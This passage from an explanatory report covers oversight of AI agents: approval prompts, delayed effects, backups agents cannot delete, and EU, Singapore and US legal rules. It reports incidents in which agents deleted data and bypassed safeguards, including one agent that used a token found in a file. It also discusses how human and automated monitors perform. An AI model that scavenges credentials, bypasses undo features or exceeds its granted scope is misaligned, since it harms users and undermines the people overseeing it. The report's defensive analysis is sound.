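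| Family photos | Probably, if the prompt named the folder | Probably, since permission covered only temporary files | Worked within 30 days | Yes, if deleted files went to the Trash |

Approval looks most useful where the agent did something nobody had asked for. In the July database loss and the deletion of the 48,000 files, the agent was trying to do permitted work but the command had a hidden effect, so an approver who saw only the command would have had little reason to stop it. This fits the experiments in which approvers did much better once they could see what a command had done.

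Delaying an action's effects looks best in every row of the table, but all five cases involve deleted data. Data is the easiest thing to copy or restore, and its deletion is the easiest action to delay. None of the five agents charged the wrong customer or sent a private document to a stranger. Delaying charges and messages by 48 hours might make the agent's work useless, and a backup could not recall a document already sent. These cases therefore support delaying deletion much more strongly than delaying or reversing actions in general.

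Asking an agent to reverse its own mistake can also add to the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

### Undo features that agents bypass

In two of the cases, the agent's route bypassed an existing undo feature, which was the delay on Railway's website in one case and the Mac's Trash in the other. Crane told Aquino that digital tools "were built around humans", and these two cases support his claim. A company can find such gaps by deleting a worthless test record through the same route its agent uses, then trying to recover it.

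Railway now offers agents a safer connection. The user signs in, chooses which projects the agent may reach, and grants short-lived access to a fixed set of functions. This should help when agents use it, but the PocketOS agent bypassed the existing safeguards with a token it found in a file. Another agent could do the same as long as such tokens remain on people's computers, so companies also need to find and cancel old credentials.

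### Backups the agent cannot delete

Broad access did the most damage when it also let an agent destroy what was needed to recover. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the database and made its backups inaccessible. In another incident, a script deleted the developer's files along with the history needed to restore them. The backups and history would have protected against some failures, such as a bad edit, but not against an agent with permission to delete everything in one place.

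If each of two backups has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail only 0.25% of the time. But if an agent holds a credential that can delete both, the second backup gives no protection against that agent. At least one copy should therefore be in a separate account whose credentials aren't stored anywhere the agent can read. The storage service should also refuse to delete that copy before a set date, even if an administrator requests it.

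The copy also has to be recent. A company that backs up once a day loses half a day's work on average if it has to restore, whereas PocketOS at first faced losing three months' worth. Somebody also has to practise restoring the copy, because a backup can fail when it is needed, as TV4's did when the producers tried to use it.

Even a perfect backup restores only the company's own records. A database restored from an old copy has no record of later charges, so the billing software might repeat them. Some PocketOS customers had a milder version of this problem when they kept paying through Stripe after their accounts had disappeared. After a restore, a company should keep automatic charges and emails switched off until somebody has compared the database with the payment processor's records.

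## Whether a person must decide even where a machine is more accurate

A finance manager who approves a $1,200 refund checks it for mistakes and commits the company to paying it. An automated approver might check refunds more accurately and still have no authority to commit the company. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for human oversight: it should reduce risk, and it should ensure that somebody is responsible when something goes wrong.

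In experiments on detection, paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while auto mode stopped about nine in ten. These results are a good reason to let a model look for dangerous commands, but they don't show who should have the final say.

### The case for a human decision

An approver can be accurate only if the question has a right answer. Whether subscription 4417 belongs to Maple has one, but whether to waive a late fee for a customer who was in hospital may not have one until somebody with authority over the company's money decides. Even if a model could predict the manager's choice 99 times in 100, it would not have the manager's consent. The user is also often the only source of the rule. In the tests of authorisation scope, most of the restrictions that agents broke did not appear anywhere the agent could have read them.

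A person can also answer for a decision. A customer who loses their service can ask the manager for reasons and appeal to the manager's boss. The company can overrule, retrain or dismiss a manager who decides badly, which gives the manager a reason to take care. A model can't be held accountable in these ways. The argument is strongest for decisions about people, such as rejecting a job applicant, and weaker for a routine renewal at a price the customer has already accepted.

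### The case against, and the problem of blame

If a human approver lets through more mistakes than a machine would, requiring a human to decide harms the people affected by the extra mistakes. A customer whose card is charged twice, for example, gains nothing from knowing that a person approved the charge.

People can also exercise authority without approving every action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director has made a decision and can answer for it without approving each salary,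 although a wrong salary could still go through if the total stayed within the limit.

The most serious objection is that a person who can't realistically catch errors may be blamed for them. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and found that public attention focused on the nearest operators, who had only limited knowledge and control.

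The manager who approved a charge to "subscription 4417" fits this description. A good receipt could make their position worse, because it proves they clicked "Allow". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people held an AI more responsible for harm when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, and held the human more responsible when the human chose both. If approving an exact action looks like choosing the means, an approval prompt could shift blame onto the manager even though the agent chose the action. This extrapolates from the paper's findings, which describe how people assign blame and don't establish who deserves it.

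Supporters of human approval can reply that this objection applies only when approval is a formality. Blaming the manager is fair if the prompt showed whose subscription it was, and the manager had time to read it and could refuse without being punished for the delay. Where a company can't provide those conditions, responsibility belongs with whoever chose the agent, its permissions and the number of prompts. This reply is persuasive, and companies can act on it. In another of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes a named owner accountable for the use of a report-writing agent and for ensuring proper oversight. The agent's developers are responsible for the guardrails, and its reviewers for checking the drafts.

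Giving a person the final say conflicts with accuracy only if the person's review replaces the machine's. In Anthropic's study, requiring approval from both the person and auto mode would have stopped slightly more dangerous commands than auto mode alone. But in Claude Cowork, choosing "Always ask" for a function switches off the automated check on it, so a manager who wants the final say loses the more accurate check. A product that ran the check first and then asked the manager would avoid this, but it would take up the manager's time.

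### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

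These provisions require people to oversee the system but not to decide each action. The article's one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Two of the general requirements are harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. Overseers can ignore a recommendation, but they can't reverse an email that has been sent, so the power to override an irreversible action is useful only before the agent takes it. The article also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". An agent that stops after charging a card but before updating the customer's record isn't in a safe state unless something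 finishes or reverses the work.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes this focus on providers for neglecting how design and working conditions cause the bias. A manager with 200 requests to clear before lunch may approve them unread despite knowing about automation bias.

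According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls *deployers*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. As evidence that this happens, the privacy professionals' association IAPP looks for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. It warns that an organisational chart isn't proof. The IAPP's three requirements would also help protect junior employees from taking the blame for a system they had no power to stop.

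The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, which is a narrower purpose than recovery. Article 12 doesn't require them to include a record's old value or a payment's number, so a company could comply and still be unable to find the charge it needs to refund.

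### Which agents count as high-risk, and from when

The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, essential services and policing. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses whether a person can afford a loan would normally be high-risk. Renewing a business subscription isn't on the list, even though the charge and the email are harder to undo than many of the listed actions.

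General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that repurposes an ordinary office agent to screen applicants can also take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

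The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement has no effect on classification, so adding an approval prompt doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. X0PA, a recruitment company among IMDA's case studies, keeps human recruiters in charge of shortlisting and final selection, but its agents would probably still be high-risk in the EU.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated this October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and by October only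 one had appeared.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's guidance comes closer to the distinctions that matter for operator agents because it includes reversibility in the risk assessment. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also acknowledges that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale, and suggests supplementing human approvals with automated monitoring, including by other agents. If the approver is unreachable, the software should refuse the action by default. The framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

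Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- **About 60% of requests**, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The person who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- **About 30%**, such as corrections to links between programs, need an engineer's approval before the agent acts.
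- **About 10%**, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

Dayos describes every action in the first group as reversible, but that group includes requests for access. If the wrong person is given access, an engineer can withdraw it, but that person will still know whatever they read.

IMDA also advises companies to audit their approvers, and suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections may mean they are approving actions without checking them. But a low rejection rate, like Claude Code's approval rate, is weak evidence of this. Testing whether approvers catch planted mistakes would be better.

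The table applies each rule to a company that wants an automated approver to decide on individual actions.

| Rule | What people must do | Can a model approve individual actions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, in general | Oversee the system, with the power to override or stop it | Yes, if people can still oversee it effectively |
| AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | Verify each match, with at least two people | No, unless the law enforcement or border exception applies |
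| AI Act, Article 26 | Monitor the system through competent, named staff | Yes, but the staff are still needed |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Approve payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other significant steps | Only between those checkpoints |

On this reading, a company using Claude Cowork would have to set payments and messages to "Always ask", not "Needs approval", to follow Singapore's advice.

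According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, France's data-protection regulator has also issued a note on agents and personal data, and its UK and Spanish counterparts have published commentary. These regulators' remit applies more directly to an email that discloses a customer's address than to a mistaken charge.

### When the law lets somebody undo a transaction

The approaches to reversal described so far depend on software or a company's goodwill, but the law sometimes gives a person the right to cancel. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model law for electronic dealings. According to the law firm Proskauer, every US state except New York has adopted it. Section 10 covers mistakes that people make when dealing with automated systems.

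Suppose the owner of a small business orders software licences through a supplier's automated system and types 100 instead of 10. The owner can cancel the order if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the supplier promptly after learning of the mistake that they didn't mean to be bound, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. In the District of Columbia's version of the rule, published by Justia, the parties can't waive this right by agreement. A simple "review your order" page is usually enough to prevent the right from arising, and the owner then has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake.

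The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* fits poorly when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, because it limits the right to undo a transaction to an error the individual made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". An owner who asked for 10 licences and whose agent ordered 100 made no error. If the agent also clicked through the review page, the supplier can argue that it offered a chance to correct the order. An owner who wants to keep control should therefore have the agent stop at that page.

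Section 10 does not help Maple either, because Maple never placed an order. It can demand its $1,200 back on the ground that a company took the money without permission.

Card payments offer another route. US federal law lets consumers dispute billing errors on a credit card, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows them, and caps their liability for unauthorised use at $50. A duplicate charge is easier to dispute than a wrong purchase by the cardholder's own agent, which a bank may treat as authorised because the cardholder gave the agent the card. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human borrowers and thieves in mind. The dispute procedure covers only consumer credit, so a business such as Maple would depend more on its contract with the card issuer.

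A dispute can conflict with an agent's recovery plan. If Maple's bank takes the $1,200 back from the company while the company's agent is also refunding it, Maple receives $2,400. The software needs to check for an open dispute before it issues any refund.

### Who pays when a compensating action fails

If the payment processor rejects the refund, the company that ran the agent still owes Maple $1,200 and has to pay it some other way. If an agent books a non-refundable flight by mistake, whoever sent the agent will usually lose the fare.

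Whether that company can recover the loss from the agent's maker depends largely on their contract. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* finds that providers of shopping agents manage such risks through contract terms, features that prevent errors, and action logs. IMDA advises companies to agree on security and performance guarantees with suppliers in advance, and to reconsider using the agent if the contract leaves gaps. For example, if a contract capped the supplier's liability at $500, the company would bear $700 of a $1,200 loss.

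Some losses fall on people who have no contract with the agent's maker and never chose to use an agent. For example, if an agent sends an email that discloses a customer's address, the customer bears the consequences.

Whether a prompt is worth its cost in the earlier calculation also depends on who bears the loss. In the renewal example, a $2 prompt prevented an expected loss of $16.80. If the company bore only $100 of each $1,200 loss and its customers bore the rest, the prompt would save the company only $1.40, so it would have no financial reason to ask. That is a good argument for outside rules on consequential actions, but it is based on the manager catching 70% of wrong charges. If a model catches more, the argument supports requiring an effective check, and only the need for authority and responsibility justifies requiring a person to do it.
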